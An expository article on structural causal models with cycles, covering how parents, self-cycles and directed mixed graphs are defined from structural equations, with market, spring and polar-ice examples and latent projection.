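# Structural causal models with cycles: parents, directed mixed graphs and solutions

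## Structural equations, noise and feedback

A structural causal model (SCM) describes a system mathematically, with one equation for each variable and a probability distribution over random noise. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of other variables and the noise. To predict the effect of a change to the system, a researcher replaces one or more equations and works out the consequences. In most textbook models, the equations run one way, from causes to effects. In a cyclic model, they refer to one another in a circle, as when the price of a product affects how much of it people buy, which in turn affects the price. Cyclic models need more careful definitions because it is no longer obvious which variables count as causes in an equation, which graph represents the model, or what counts as a solution.

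*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) traces SCMs back to genetics, econometrics, electrical engineering and the social sciences. The geneticist Sewall Wright published his path diagrams in 1921. The economist Trygve Haavelmo analysed systems of simultaneous equations in 1943, and the engineer Samuel Mason drew signal flow graphs for feedback circuits in the 1950s. According to *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025), Philip Wright set out a structural equation model of supply and demand in 1928 and used weather conditions to help estimate how strongly demand responds to price. Feedback has therefore been part of the subject from early on, although the theory of models without it is much better developed.

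A teaching case, *Ralph's structural queries* (2017), has a typical market model:

Q = b1·P + d1·H + U1

P = b2·Q + d2·W + U2

Here Q is the quantity that buyers demand, P the unit price, H household income and W the wage rate in production. The b's and d's are fixed numbers. U1 and U2 stand for all the other, unobserved factors that affect demand and price. Price and quantity each appear in the other's equation.

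Q and P are the endogenous variables, whose values the equations are meant to determine. The other four are exogenous, meaning they come from outside the model and have no equation of their own. This division is the modeller's choice, and an economist could make W endogenous by adding an equation for wages. Forré and Mooij (2025), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality*, explain that a model has to stop adding causes somewhere, or it would go on without end. They also assume that no endogenous variable causes an exogenous one, so W would be in the wrong group if high prices pushed up wages.

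The equations are called structural because ordinary algebra can change their causal meaning. If we solve the first equation for P, the same numbers satisfy it, but it now describes how price is determined, and the model no longer has an equation for quantity.

### The formal definition

Bongers and colleagues define an SCM as a tuple, that is, an ordered list, with six parts:

M = ⟨I, J, X, E, f, P_E⟩

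- I is a finite set of labels for the endogenous variables. In the market model it is {Q, P}.
- J is a finite set of labels for the exogenous variables, and shares no label with I. In the market model it is {H, W, U1, U2}.
- X is the product of the ranges of the endogenous variables. If Q and P can be any real numbers, X is the plane, and a point x in X is one joint choice of values for both.
- E is the corresponding product for the exogenous variables, here a four-dimensional space with points e.
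- f is a measurable function from X × E to X. Its component f_i is the causal mechanism of variable i, the right-hand side of that variable's equation. Measurability is a mild technical condition which ensures that events defined through f have probabilities.
- P_E is the exogenous distribution. It is a product measure, built from one separate probability distribution for each exogenous variable.

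(The ranges must also be "standard measurable spaces", a class that covers finite sets, the real line and most other spaces a modeller would want.) The structural equations are then

x_i = f_i(x, e), one for each i in I.

The function f_i takes the whole of x as its input, including x_i itself. That looks odd, but Bongers and colleagues have a use for it. In their own market model, demand and supply each depend on price, and price rises or falls at a rate equal to demand minus supply. It comes to rest when the two are equal. They write the price equation as

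x_P = x_P + (x_D − x_S),

which holds exactly when demand x_D equals supply x_S. A definition that kept x_P off the right-hand side would shut this model out.

The tuple does not guarantee that the equations have a solution. Bongers and colleagues deliberately left the random variables that solve a model out of the definition of an SCM, so that a set of equations with no solution or many solutions still counts as one.

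### Why the noise terms are independent

Because P_E is a product measure, the exogenous variables are independent. This seems restrictive, since a cold winter, for example, may raise both the demand for heating oil and the cost of shipping it, in which case U1 and U2 move together.

A modeller can merge the dependent noise terms U1 and U2 into a single exogenous variable with two components, (U1, U2), that enters both equations. As Bongers and colleagues point out, grouping dependent noise terms in this way turns any model with dependent noise into an equivalent one with independent noise, so assuming independent noise excludes nothing. The assumption is also useful in practice because any outside influence that two endogenous variables share has to appear in the model as a shared exogenous variable, which a graph can display.

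It would be a mistake to conclude that shared noise and correlated noise are interchangeable. Bongers and colleagues give a counterexample with three independent standard normal noise terms:

x1 = e1 + e3

x2 = x1·e3 + e2

Suppose someone tries to replace these with a model in which x1 has one noise term and x2 has another, possibly correlated with the first, and in which x2 always increases with its own noise. If an experimenter holds x1 at a value ξ, then x2 is normal with mean zero and variance 1 + ξ². To match this for every ξ, the rival equation must amount to x2 = √(1 + x1²) times a standard normal noise term. But when nobody intervenes, x2/√(1 + x1²) has a mean above zero in the original model, because x1 and e3 tend to have the same sign. The rival model therefore fails on the observational data. (The proof also assumes that the rival noise has a continuous and strictly increasing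 distribution function.)

### "Almost every" noise value

Many definitions in this field require a condition to hold "for almost every e", which means that the noise values for which it fails have total probability zero. Bongers and colleagues give an example in which the noise variable e can be −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities one half, zero and one half. The equations x = e² + e − 1 and x = e agree at −1 and 1 and disagree only at 0. Because 0 has probability zero, the two models have the same solutions, and it would be pointless to treat them as different.

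The full phrase is usually "for almost every e and for all x", and the order matters. Let e be uniform between 0 and 1, and consider the statement "x is not equal to e". For any fixed x in that interval, the statement holds for almost every e. But no e makes it hold for all x, because it fails when x = e. The definitions use the stricter order, in which the statement must hold for every x once a single negligible set of noise values has been excluded. Bongers and colleagues cannot weaken "all x" to "almost every x" in the obvious way, because a cyclic model may have no distribution over x, or several, with which to define "almost every".

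### Perfect interventions

A perfect intervention replaces a variable's structural equation with one that sets the variable to a constant. If a regulator fixes the price at 10, written do(P = 10), the equation for P becomes P = 10 and the equation for Q stays the same. Wages then no longer influence price, but income still influences demand.

In the general definition, a perfect intervention sets any subset of the endogenous variables to chosen constants. It replaces the mechanism of each variable in the subset with that variable's constant, and leaves the other mechanisms f_i and the noise distribution unchanged. Real interventions are often less precise. A policy may only shift a mechanism, or may disturb several variables at once. Bongers and colleagues consider such cases at least as relevant, but work with perfect interventions.

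The idea goes back to Haavelmo. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, recounts how Haavelmo imagined a government that adjusts its spending to keep national income at a given level while the equations for consumption and private investment still hold. Haavelmo modeled this by adding an adjustable term to the income equation. In 1960, Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified this by "wiping out" the equation.

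Haavelmo's paper also contains, up to the choice of letters, the standard small example of a cyclic model:

x1 = a·x2 + e1

x2 = b·x1 + e2

The numbers a and b measure how strongly each variable responds to the other. Under do(X1 = x), the first equation drops out and the second becomes x2 = b·x + e2. Raising x by one unit therefore raises the average of x2 by b. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review of methods for learning causal structure from data, notes that this effect is the same as in a model without feedback, because fixing X1 stops X2 from affecting it.

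Without an intervention, b is harder to find. The noise e2 affects x2, which affects x1, so x1 depends on e2 in the equation for x2. An ordinary regression of x2 on x1 therefore mixes the influences of x1 and e2, and generally misses b. Pearl describes a 1992 dispute over this point. The economist Arthur Goldberger read such a coefficient as the effect of setting a variable to a given value. The statistician Nanny Wermuth objected that it did not match the average in the data when the variable happens to take that value. Pearl concludes that both were right, because the coefficient describes an experiment, and the joint distribution of passively observed data need not determine it.

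### Graph vocabulary

A graph of a model has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another when the second depends directly on the first. In cyclic models, "depends" must be defined carefully. A path is a sequence of distinct nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next. A path is directed if every edge is an arrow pointing to the next node. If a directed path leads from i to j, i is an ancestor of j and j is a descendant of i. By convention, every node is also its own ancestor and descendant.

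A cycle is a directed path from i to j together with an arrow from j back to i. An arrow from a node to itself is also a cycle. Forré and Mooij give an example from the North Pole with three variables: temperature, the amount of sea ice, and the amount of sunlight the area absorbs. Higher temperatures melt ice, the area absorbs more sunlight when there is less ice, and absorbing more sunlight raises the temperature.

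A strongly connected component is a maximal set of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other by following arrows. The three polar variables form one. If a fourth variable, shipping traffic, depended on the ice but affected none of the other three, it would be a component by itself. Shrinking each component to a single node always leaves a graph without cycles, so the components of any model can be ordered so that every arrow between them points from an earlier component to a later one.

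In the graph, a perfect intervention removes every arrow into the variable it fixes. For example, fixing the amount of sea ice removes the arrow from temperature to ice, which breaks the feedback loop between them.

### Where cycles come from

Causes precede their effects, so a sufficiently detailed description over time has no cycles. Today's temperature affects tomorrow's ice, which affects the sunlight absorbed the day after. Cycles appear when a model leaves out the time steps.

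One way to leave them out is to describe only where a system settles. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, showed under which conditions an SCM can describe the equilibrium states of a system of differential equations, including how they respond to interventions. Bongers and colleagues illustrate this with masses on springs. Take two masses on a line between walls at 0 and L, joined to the walls and to each other by three identical springs. With friction the masses stop moving eventually, and setting the total force on each to zero gives

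Q1 = Q2/2

Q2 = (Q1 + L)/2

where Q1 and Q2 are the resting positions. Each mass rests midway between its neighbours, so each position depends on the other. Clamping the first mass at some point ξ replaces the first equation with Q1 = ξ, and the second mass then settles halfway between ξ and the far wall, just as it would on a laboratory bench. The size of the masses and the amount of friction have dropped out of the equations, although both affect how the system moves on its way to rest. Different dynamics can therefore lead to the same SCM.

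Coarse measurement has a similar effect. In a data set of yearly averages for the polar variables, each variable both influences and responds to the others within the same year. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) recommends cyclic models when researchers sample a system more slowly than its fastest feedback loop, and lists gene regulation, hormone systems and predator–prey populations among their applications.

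Sometimes the direction of causation varies. Forré and Mooij give the example of an electrical resistor, where the voltage determines the current if the resistor is connected to a voltage source, and the current determines the voltage if it is connected to a current source. If a coin flip decides which source to use, no single acyclic graph over these variables covers both cases. Agents can also create cycles when each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) treats the conditions for an equilibrium among such agents as structural equations that depend on one another.

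### What acyclic models guarantee

In an acyclic model, the variables can be ordered so that each equation uses only noise and earlier variables. Computing the variables in this order gives each one exactly one value for each draw of the noise, so the model has exactly one probability distribution over all of them. A perfect intervention removes dependencies and adds none, so the same order still works and the changed model also has exactly one distribution. Acyclicity also means that a modeller can eliminate a variable by substituting its equation into the rest, that the graph shows which variables must be independent of which, and that an intervention can affect only the descendants of the variable it fixes.

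Bongers and colleagues show that each of these properties can fail once cycles are allowed. A cyclic model may have no solution, or several solutions with different distributions. A model with exactly one distribution may no longer have exactly one after an intervention, and whether this happens can depend on which variable the experimenter fixes. Eliminating a variable may be impossible without changing the model's predictions about the others. Two variables may be dependent when the standard graphical test implies they are independent, and intervening on one variable may change another even if no directed path leads from the first to the second. Bongers and colleagues also prove that each property returns under suitable conditions, most of which require some part of the equations to have a unique solution. Even the pair x1 = a·x2 + e1 and x2 = b·x1 + e2 needs such a condition, because neither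 variable can be computed first and the number of solutions depends on a and b.

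## When one variable counts as a parent of another

A variable's parents are the variables it depends on through its own structural equation. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable. A modeller can list the parents first, as part of the model, and then choose functions that use only the listed variables, or write down the functions first and work out the parents from them. For most textbook models, both approaches give the same parents. They can give different parents when a function has an input it never uses, or when a variable appears on both sides of its own equation.

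### Parents that the modeller lists

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* starts with the graph. The parents of a variable are the nodes with an arrow into it, and the variable's function takes those parents and a noise term as inputs. Work on cyclic models often also starts with the graph. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), for example, allows cycles in the graph but requires the equations to have exactly one solution for almost every noise value.

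Listing the parents is convenient for researchers who want to learn a graph from data, because they can propose a graph and then fit functions to it. But an arrow in a listed graph only permits a dependence. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026) makes this explicit for acyclic models without probabilities. It defines a model as a graph and a family of functions, and requires every dependence in the functions to have an arrow in the graph. The graph may still contain an arrow from A to B if B's function never uses A. Makhija calls a model "exact" if its graph has no unused arrows.

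If a graph has arrows that the functions don't use, it may not match the functions after an intervention. Makhija proves that when the graph is derived from the functions, deleting the arrows always gives the same graph as changing the functions and deriving the graph again. When the modeller supplies the graph, the two results match for every intervention only if the model is exact. For example, if the supplied graph has one arrow, from A to B, and the functions use neither variable, fixing A deletes no arrows because none point into A. The graph still shows A influencing B, although B's function doesn't use A.

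### The plain test and where it misleads

The obvious test for whether an input to a function is a parent is to change that input, hold all the others fixed, and check whether the output can change. Makhija defines dependence this way. For the market equation Q = b1·P + d1·H + U1, with b1 and d1 both nonzero, the test correctly gives P, H and U1 as the parents of Q.

The test identifies every parent, but it can also count variables that are not parents. One reason is that a function may depend on an input only at noise values that have probability zero. Suppose e is normally distributed, and x2 equals x1 when e is 0 and equals e otherwise. Changing x1 can change x2 only when e is 0, which has probability zero, but the test still counts x1 as a parent of x2.

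A bigger problem arises when a variable appears in its own equation. Consider

x1 = x1 − x1²

In the equation x1 = x1 − x1², the right-hand side depends on x1, since an input of 1 gives 0 and an input of 2 gives −2. But subtracting x1 from both sides leaves x1² = 0, so the equation is equivalent to x1 = 0. An arrow from x1 to itself would wrongly suggest feedback.

An unrelated variable can enter in the same way:

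x1 = x1 − (1 + x2²)·(x1 − e1)

The right-hand side changes with x2 whenever x1 differs from e1. However, 1 + x2² is never zero, so the equation holds exactly when x1 = e1, and setting x2 to a new value never changes x1. The plain test fails here because it compares the function's outputs at inputs where the equation does not hold. The model depends only on which values of x1 satisfy the equation.

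### The definition

Bongers and colleagues therefore define parents in terms of equations. A variable k, endogenous or exogenous, is a parent of an endogenous variable i if and only if there is no measurable function f̃_i of all the variables except k such that, for almost every e and for all x,

x_i = f_i(x, e) if and only if x_i = f̃_i(x_∖k, e_∖k)

The subscript ∖k means "with k left out". Variable k is a parent of i if no equation whose right-hand side omits k is equivalent to i's own equation. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* adopts this definition, as do Claassen and Mooij (2023) in *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs*. Claassen and Mooij informally say that the function "does depend" on the variable. That is a good guide for ordinary equations, but it gives the wrong answer for x1 = x1 − x1².

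Several parts of the definition matter:

- **"There is no function."** A single suitable replacement is enough to show that k is not a parent. To show that k is a parent, one has to rule out every possible replacement.
- **"If and only if."** The two equations must hold for the same values of x_i, but the two functions may differ elsewhere. The functions x1 − x1² and 0 differ at most inputs, yet both equations hold only at x1 = 0.
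- **"All the variables except k."** Here k can be i itself. A variable is then its own parent if no function of the other variables can replace its equation.
- **"For almost every e."** This removes dependences that appear only at noise values with probability zero, such as the one on x1 in the example with normal noise.
- **"For all x."** This includes values that the endogenous variables never take without an intervention. Suppose x1 = 5 and x2 = x1 + e2. The equation x2 = 5 + e2 would fit the observations equally well, but it fails once an experimenter sets x1 to 6. So x1 is a parent of x2, even though it never varies by itself.

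Exogenous variables have no parents, because they have no equations.

A variable can be a parent of another without having any overall effect on it. In one of Makhija's examples, A, B and Y are each 0 or 1. B copies A, and Y is 1 exactly when A and B differ. Setting A to either value leaves Y at 0, because B takes the same value. A is still a parent of Y, since changing A while holding B fixed changes Y.

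The definition differs from the plain test mainly when a function takes its own variable as an input. Otherwise, the two agree except on noise values of probability zero, because the equation gives x_i exactly one value for each choice of the other variables. Any replacement has to give the same value, so it can leave out an input only if changing that input makes no difference.

### A worked example

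Bongers and colleagues use the equation

x1 = x1 − x1² + α·e1²

where α is a fixed number and e1 is noise. Subtracting x1 from both sides gives x1² = α·e1². The parents of x1 now depend on α.

If α = 0, the equation reduces to x1 = x1 − x1², which is equivalent to x1 = 0. The constant function 0 depends on neither x1 nor e1, so x1 has no parents.

If α is positive, the equation has two roots, √α·|e1| and −√α·|e1|, whenever e1 is not 0. For instance, with α = 4 and e1 = 3, the roots are 6 and −6. A function that leaves out x1 can give only one value for each e1, so it cannot reproduce both roots. Hence x1 is a parent of itself, and the graph shows this self-cycle as an arrow from x1 back to x1.

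If α is negative, the equation has no root unless e1 = 0, because a square cannot be negative. A replacement that leaves out x1 also fails, because it always gives one value when the original equation has none. The self-cycle therefore remains, provided that e1 is not always 0.

For e1 to be a parent, the roots of the equation must vary with e1. Bongers and colleagues treat e1 as a parent whenever α is not zero and e1 varies, which is correct for positive α and normal noise. But with negative α and normal noise, the equation has no root for almost every e1. It can then be replaced by x1 = x1 + 1, which also has no root and does not use e1, so a strict application of the definition gives no arrow from e1. Similarly, if α is positive and e1 is 1 or −1 with equal probability, e1² is always 1, and x1 = x1 − x1² + α has the same roots without using e1.

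### Noise with a constant value

The same model contains the equation

x5 = x4·e3

Suppose x5 = e3·x4. If e3 varies, both x4 and e3 are parents of x5. If e3 equals 2 with probability one, the equation is equivalent to x5 = 2·x4, so only x4 is a parent. If e3 equals 0 with probability one, the equation is equivalent to x5 = 0, so x5 has no parents. The parents therefore depend on the noise distribution as well as on the functions.

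This affects how a modeller should read a missing arrow. In the spring model, the second mass rests at Q2 = (Q1 + L)/2, where L is the distance between the walls. The *Supplement to “Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables”* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues) treats L as a fixed parameter but notes that a modeller could make it exogenous. If L varies from one apparatus to the next, it is a parent of Q2. If every apparatus has the same L, there is no arrow from L to Q2, even though moving a wall would move the mass. A modeller who wants to study that intervention has to make L endogenous.

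A constant endogenous variable can still count as a parent, because experimenters can intervene on it. The definition has "for all x" but only "for almost every e" because the model allows interventions on endogenous variables but keeps the noise distribution fixed.

### Equivalent models

The idea of replacing one equation with another also gives a notion of sameness for whole models. Bongers and colleagues call two SCMs equivalent if they have the same variables, ranges and noise distribution, and if for each endogenous variable i, for almost every e and for all x,

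x_i = f_i(x, e) if and only if x_i = f̃_i(x, e)

Equivalent models have the same solutions. This remains true after any perfect intervention, since the intervention puts the same constants into both models and leaves each remaining equation equivalent to its counterpart. Each variable also has the same parents in both models, because any function that can replace f_i can also replace f̃_i.

The equations have to match one by one. It is not enough for two models to have the same solutions overall. Compare these two:

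- Model A: x1 = e1 and x2 = x1
- Model B: x1 = e1 and x2 = e1

In both models x1 and x2 always equal e1. But the two equations for x2 give different values whenever x1 differs from e1, so the models are not equivalent. Under do(X1 = 5), x2 becomes 5 in model A and stays at e1 in model B. The only parent of x2 is x1 in model A and e1 in model B.

### Structurally minimal models

A model is structurally minimal if, for every input, each function depends only on the parents of its variable. The equation x1 = x1 − x1² fails this condition because its right-hand side depends on x1, but x1 has no parents. Replacing the right-hand side with 0 makes the equation satisfy the condition.

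Bongers and colleagues prove that every SCM has an equivalent version that is structurally minimal. They remove the non-parents one at a time, each time replacing the function with an equivalent one whose output does not depend on the removed variable. After finitely many steps, only the parents are left as inputs.

Variables that can be left out separately can also be left out together. This could fail if the exogenous variables were dependent. Suppose that e1 and e2 vary but are always equal, and that x1 = e1. The equation x1 = e2 would work equally well, so neither e1 nor e2 would count as a parent, and x1 would vary without having any parents. The definition of an SCM rules this out by requiring the exogenous variables to be independent.

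On a structurally minimal model, the plain test gives exactly the right parents, which makes such models convenient in proofs. For example, to show that the equations of an acyclic model have a unique solution, Bongers and colleagues switch to a minimal version and then substitute the functions into one another, in order from parents to children. The substitution would not work if a function still used a variable that comes later in the order.

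In the modular SCMs of Forré and Mooij, the modeller supplies a graph at the start, together with a solution function for each of its loops (sets of variables that can all reach one another by arrows within the set). According to the supplement by Bongers and colleagues, the graph derived from such a model's equations is in general sparser than this listed graph and may have fewer loops, so the listed graph can make a system look more cyclic than it is.

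### What a self-cycle means

Bongers and colleagues prove that a variable has no self-cycle exactly when its own equation has a unique solution for it, for almost every noise value and every value of the other variables. A self-cycle therefore means that this condition fails, not that the variable influences itself over time, as when this year's population affects next year's.

The argument is short. If x_i has no self-cycle, some function of the other variables can replace its equation, and that function gives x_i exactly one value. Conversely, if the equation always has exactly one solution for x_i, the rule that assigns this solution is a function of the other variables, and it can replace the equation. (The rule also has to be measurable, which Bongers and colleagues prove separately.)

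For a linear equation the check is easy. Write

x_i = B_ii·x_i + r

where B_ii is the coefficient of x_i in its own equation and r stands for all the other terms. Then (1 − B_ii)·x_i = r. If B_ii is not 1, dividing by 1 − B_ii gives a unique solution, so there is no self-cycle. For example, x1 = ½·x1 + x2 + e1 is equivalent to x1 = 2·x2 + 2·e1. The rewritten equation also shows that raising x2 by one unit raises x1 by two units, which the original coefficient of 1 hides. If B_ii is exactly 1, x_i cancels and leaves 0 = r. Then every value of x_i satisfies the equation when r is 0, and no value does otherwise.

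This partly explains why many researchers exclude self-cycles. *SCOUT* (2026), a method for learning cyclic graphs from experiments, and *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (2025) both exclude them to avoid extra problems with identifiability, which is whether the model can be determined from data. In the linear example, no observation or perfect intervention could show whether the coefficient of x1 in its own equation is ½ or 0, because the two versions are equivalent. Leaving each variable out of its own equation removes this ambiguity, and in linear models it excludes only the case B_ii = 1.

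That case includes the earlier market equation x_P = x_P + (x_D − x_S), where the coefficient of price is 1, so price has a self-cycle. If an experimenter fixed demand and supply at the same level, any price would satisfy the equation, and if the levels differed, none would. In the full model, demand and supply respond to price:

x_D = β_D·x_P + e_D

x_S = β_S·x_P + e_S

with β_D negative and β_S positive. The three equations together do determine the price, as (e_D − e_S)/(β_S − β_D). Bongers and colleagues report that Thomas Richardson and James Robins had argued that no SCM can represent this market. They reply that one can, as long as the definition allows self-cycles.

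A self-cycle is therefore a property of one equation and does not determine how many solutions the whole model has. The price has a self-cycle, but its model has a unique solution. The equations x1 = x2 and x2 = x1 have no self-cycles, but any value shared by x1 and x2 satisfies them. The cases of positive and negative α show that an equation with a self-cycle can have either too many solutions or none.

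### Conventions in research on agents

Research on AI agents uses simpler conventions. In *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), each function in an SCM takes all the endogenous variables and one noise term as inputs. The paper draws an arrow from V to W when W's function depends on the value of V, but never allows an arrow from a variable to itself.

Kenton and colleagues' ban on self-loops excludes very little under their other assumptions. In their appendix, they assume that the equations have a unique solution and still do under every intervention. If an intervention fixes every variable except V, the remaining equation must therefore have a unique solution for V. This means that V has no self-cycle in the sense of Bongers and colleagues, and a modeller can always rewrite the equation without V on the right-hand side. The convention lets a reader find the arrows by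 inspecting the functions, but the modeller has to do the rewriting first, and the graph may still contain arrows for dependences that occur with probability zero.

For causal games, which are causal models with decisions and utilities, Kenton and colleagues list the parents of each decision instead, because a decision has no structural equation until the agent adopts a decision rule. The listed parents are the variables whose values are available to the agent when it decides. One of their examples is a mouse that goes left or right in search of cheese. If the mouse could see the cheese before moving, a modeller would list the cheese's position as a parent of the decision, even if the mouse always went right. A graph derived from that mouse's behaviour would have no arrow from the cheese's position to the decision. Listing the available information helps in finding a better decision rule,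 but readers can no longer tell from the graph which of that information the agent uses.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which studies when a group of agents counts as a single agent, combines both approaches in one model. The modeller supplies an acyclic graph for the ordinary variables, and each variable's function takes only its parents in that graph and a noise term. The mechanism variables, which represent the rules that set the ordinary ones, have no listed graph. Each mechanism variable's function takes the values of all the other mechanism variables, but not its own. These variables may depend on one another in a cycle, and their functions involve no noise.

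As a result, each mechanism equation has exactly one solution for its own variable, and self-cycles cannot arise. The plain test and the definition of Bongers and colleagues also give the same parents for these variables, because there are no noise values to set aside. The convention excludes equations that allow more than one value for their own variable. Suppose two decision rules, 0 and 1, are equally good for an agent in some circumstances. In the framework of Bongers and colleagues, a modeller can use the equation r = r for the agent's rule r in those circumstances. Both values satisfy this equation, but it creates a self-cycle. Jørgensen and colleagues have to give the agent a function that picks one of the two rules.

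## Drawing the directed mixed graph from the model

Once a modeller knows the parents of every variable, drawing the graph is mechanical. Bongers and colleagues define two graphs for each SCM. The augmented graph has a node for every variable, including the noise, and the directed mixed graph has nodes only for the endogenous variables. A modeller can draw both in four steps:

1. Find all the parents, endogenous and exogenous, of each endogenous variable.
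2. Draw a node for every variable and an arrow from each parent to its child. This is the augmented graph.
3. Erase the exogenous nodes and the arrows that start from them.
4. Join two endogenous variables by a bidirected edge (↔) if they had an exogenous parent in common. The result is the directed mixed graph.

A directed mixed graph consists of a set of nodes, a set of arrows and a set of bidirected edges. An arrow is an ordered pair of nodes and may lead from a node to itself. A bidirected edge is an unordered pair of distinct nodes. Since the arrows and the bidirected edges form separate sets, two nodes can have an arrow in each direction and a bidirected edge between them.

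A bidirected edge X ↔ Y means that some noise variable appears in the equations of both X and Y. Neither variable has to influence the other, so the edge is not shorthand for X → Y and Y → X. Cycles consist only of directed edges, so bidirected edges never create one.

### A model with five variables

The equations for x1 and x5 in the discussion of parents come from a model with five endogenous variables and three noise variables. Suppose α is positive and e1, e2 and e3 are independent and normally distributed.

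| Equation | Endogenous parents | Exogenous parents |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = x1 − x1² + α·e1² | x1 | e1 |
| x2 = x1 + x3 + x4 + e1 | x1, x3, x4 | e1 |
| x3 = −x4 + e2 | x4 | e2 |
| x4 = x2 + e2 | x2 | e2 |
| x5 = x4·e3 | x4 | e3 |

The augmented graph has eight nodes and twelve arrows. Five arrows start from noise variables: e1 → 1, e1 → 2, e2 → 3, e2 → 4 and e3 → 5. The other seven join endogenous variables and carry over to the directed mixed graph:

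1 → 1, 1 → 2, 3 → 2, 4 → 2, 2 → 4, 4 → 3, 4 → 5

Variables 1 and 2 share e1, and variables 3 and 4 share e2, so the directed mixed graph also has two bidirected edges:

1 ↔ 2, 3 ↔ 4

The graph's three cycles are the self-cycle 1 → 1, 2 → 4 → 2, and 2 → 4 → 3 → 2. Variables 2, 3 and 4 can all reach one another, so they form a strongly connected component. Variables 1 and 5 are each a component by themselves, with 1 upstream of {2, 3, 4} and 5 downstream.

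A bidirected edge requires a noise variable that is a parent of both endpoints. The noise variable e1 affects both x1 and x4, but it affects x4 only through x2, so there is no edge 1 ↔ 4. The edges 1 ↔ 2 and 2 → 4 already show this route.

The edges also depend on α and the noise distribution. If α were 0, x1 would have no parents, and the graph would lose 1 → 1 and 1 ↔ 2. If e2 were constant, 3 ↔ 4 would disappear. If e3 were constant at 2, the augmented graph would lose the arrow e3 → 5, but the directed mixed graph would stay the same, because noise that enters only one equation does not appear in it. The directed mixed graph therefore does not show whether x5 is an exact function of x4. Bongers and colleagues use the augmented graph as their standard picture because it has more detail.

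### Projecting out hidden variables

Erasing the noise nodes is a special case of a more general operation, the latent projection, which removes any chosen set of nodes from a graph and records the connections that ran through them. Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma described it in 1991, according to *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017). Bongers and colleagues define it for graphs with cycles. Let L be the set of nodes to hide. The projection keeps the other nodes and draws these edges between them:

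- **i → j** if one can follow arrows from i to j passing only through nodes in L on the way. A single arrow from i to j counts, and i and j may be the same node.
- **i ↔ j**, for distinct i and j, if some node in L leads to both i and j along arrows that pass only through L. The edge also appears if the graph has a bidirected edge from whose two ends one can reach i and j in this way. Either end may already be i or j, so existing bidirected edges between visible nodes survive.

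The directed mixed graph is the augmented graph with all the noise variables projected out. No arrow points into a noise variable, so no directed path between endogenous variables passes through one, and the projection adds no arrows. The augmented graph has no bidirected edges, so the projection has a bidirected edge between i and j exactly when some noise variable has arrows to both, which is the condition in step 4.

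A modeller can also hide an endogenous variable. Suppose x2 in the five-variable model is unobservable. Projecting it out turns 1 → 2 → 4 into 1 → 4 and 3 → 2 → 4 into 3 → 4. The loop 4 → 2 → 4 becomes a self-cycle at 4. The edge 1 ↔ 2 followed by 2 → 4 becomes 1 ↔ 4. Substituting the equation for x2 into the one for x4 confirms this:

x4 = x1 + x3 + x4 + e1 + e2

The variable x4 has coefficient 1 in its own equation, which gives the self-cycle. It now shares the parent e1 with x1. A modeller can hide x2 before or after the noise and get the same result.

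The projected graph may have more arrows than the graph of the remaining equations. One model in the supplement by Bongers and colleagues has x1 = e1, x3 = x1 and x2 = x1 − x3. Projecting out x3 leaves the arrow 1 → 2, but substituting for x3 gives x2 = 0, so x2 has no parents. The original graph has two routes from x1 to x2 but doesn't show that their effects cancel. In some cyclic models, the graph of the remaining equations has an arrow that the projected graph lacks.

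### What bidirected edges leave out

Each bidirected edge joins two variables, but a noise variable can affect three or more. Suppose one noise variable enters the equations of X1, X2 and X3, and no arrows join these three variables. Then the directed mixed graph has the edges 1 ↔ 2, 2 ↔ 3 and 1 ↔ 3. It would have the same edges if there were instead three independent noise variables a, b and c, where X1 and X2 share a, X2 and X3 share b, and X1 and X3 share c.

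These two models can produce different data. With one shared source, the three variables can behave like fair coins that always land the same way, since each can copy the source. Three pairwise sources cannot produce this. Once a is fixed, X1 depends only on c and X2 only on b (apart from any private noise), so X1 and X2 are independent. Two independent variables that always agree must be constant, so a alone determines their common value. The same argument applied to X2 and X3 shows that b alone determines it. But a and b are independent, so the value cannot vary. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) states more generally that one joint hidden parent allows every distribution over the three variables, while three pairwise hidden parents do not.

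Robin Evans proposed a remedy in *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014), a version of the latent projection that uses hyperedges, which can join any number of variables. A source shared by all three variables becomes the hyperedge {1, 2, 3}, and three sources that are each shared by a different pair become {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Forré and Mooij use graphs with hyperedges for their modular SCMs, which may contain cycles.

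The augmented graph also avoids the problem, but it can record distinctions that make no difference to the data. Suppose X1, X2 and X3 share one noise variable, and X1 and X2 share a second. The second is redundant, because its values can be included as an extra component of the first. Evans's projection is the same with or without the second variable. Carey and colleagues report that two acyclic graphs with hidden variables have the same projection if and only if no experiment on the visible variables can distinguish them.

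Carey and colleagues also warn against using a bidirected edge for a correlation that comes from selection. Suppose U and V are independent fair coins, and a researcher keeps only the cases in which they match. U and V are perfectly correlated in the retained data, and one published method represents this by U ↔ V. If the researcher sets V to 0, U is 0 in every retained case, whereas before it was 0 in only half of them. If the correlation came from a hidden common cause, setting V would not change U. Bongers and colleagues define a bidirected edge to represent only shared noise.

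### Dependent noise

Step 4 accounts only for shared noise variables, so a modeller with dependent noise terms must first merge them into one exogenous variable, as described earlier.

If all the exogenous variables in the market model are independent, the graph over quantity and price has the arrows P → Q and Q → P and no bidirected edge. If U1 and U2 are dependent, the variable that merges them is a parent of both Q and P, so the graph also has the edge Q ↔ P.

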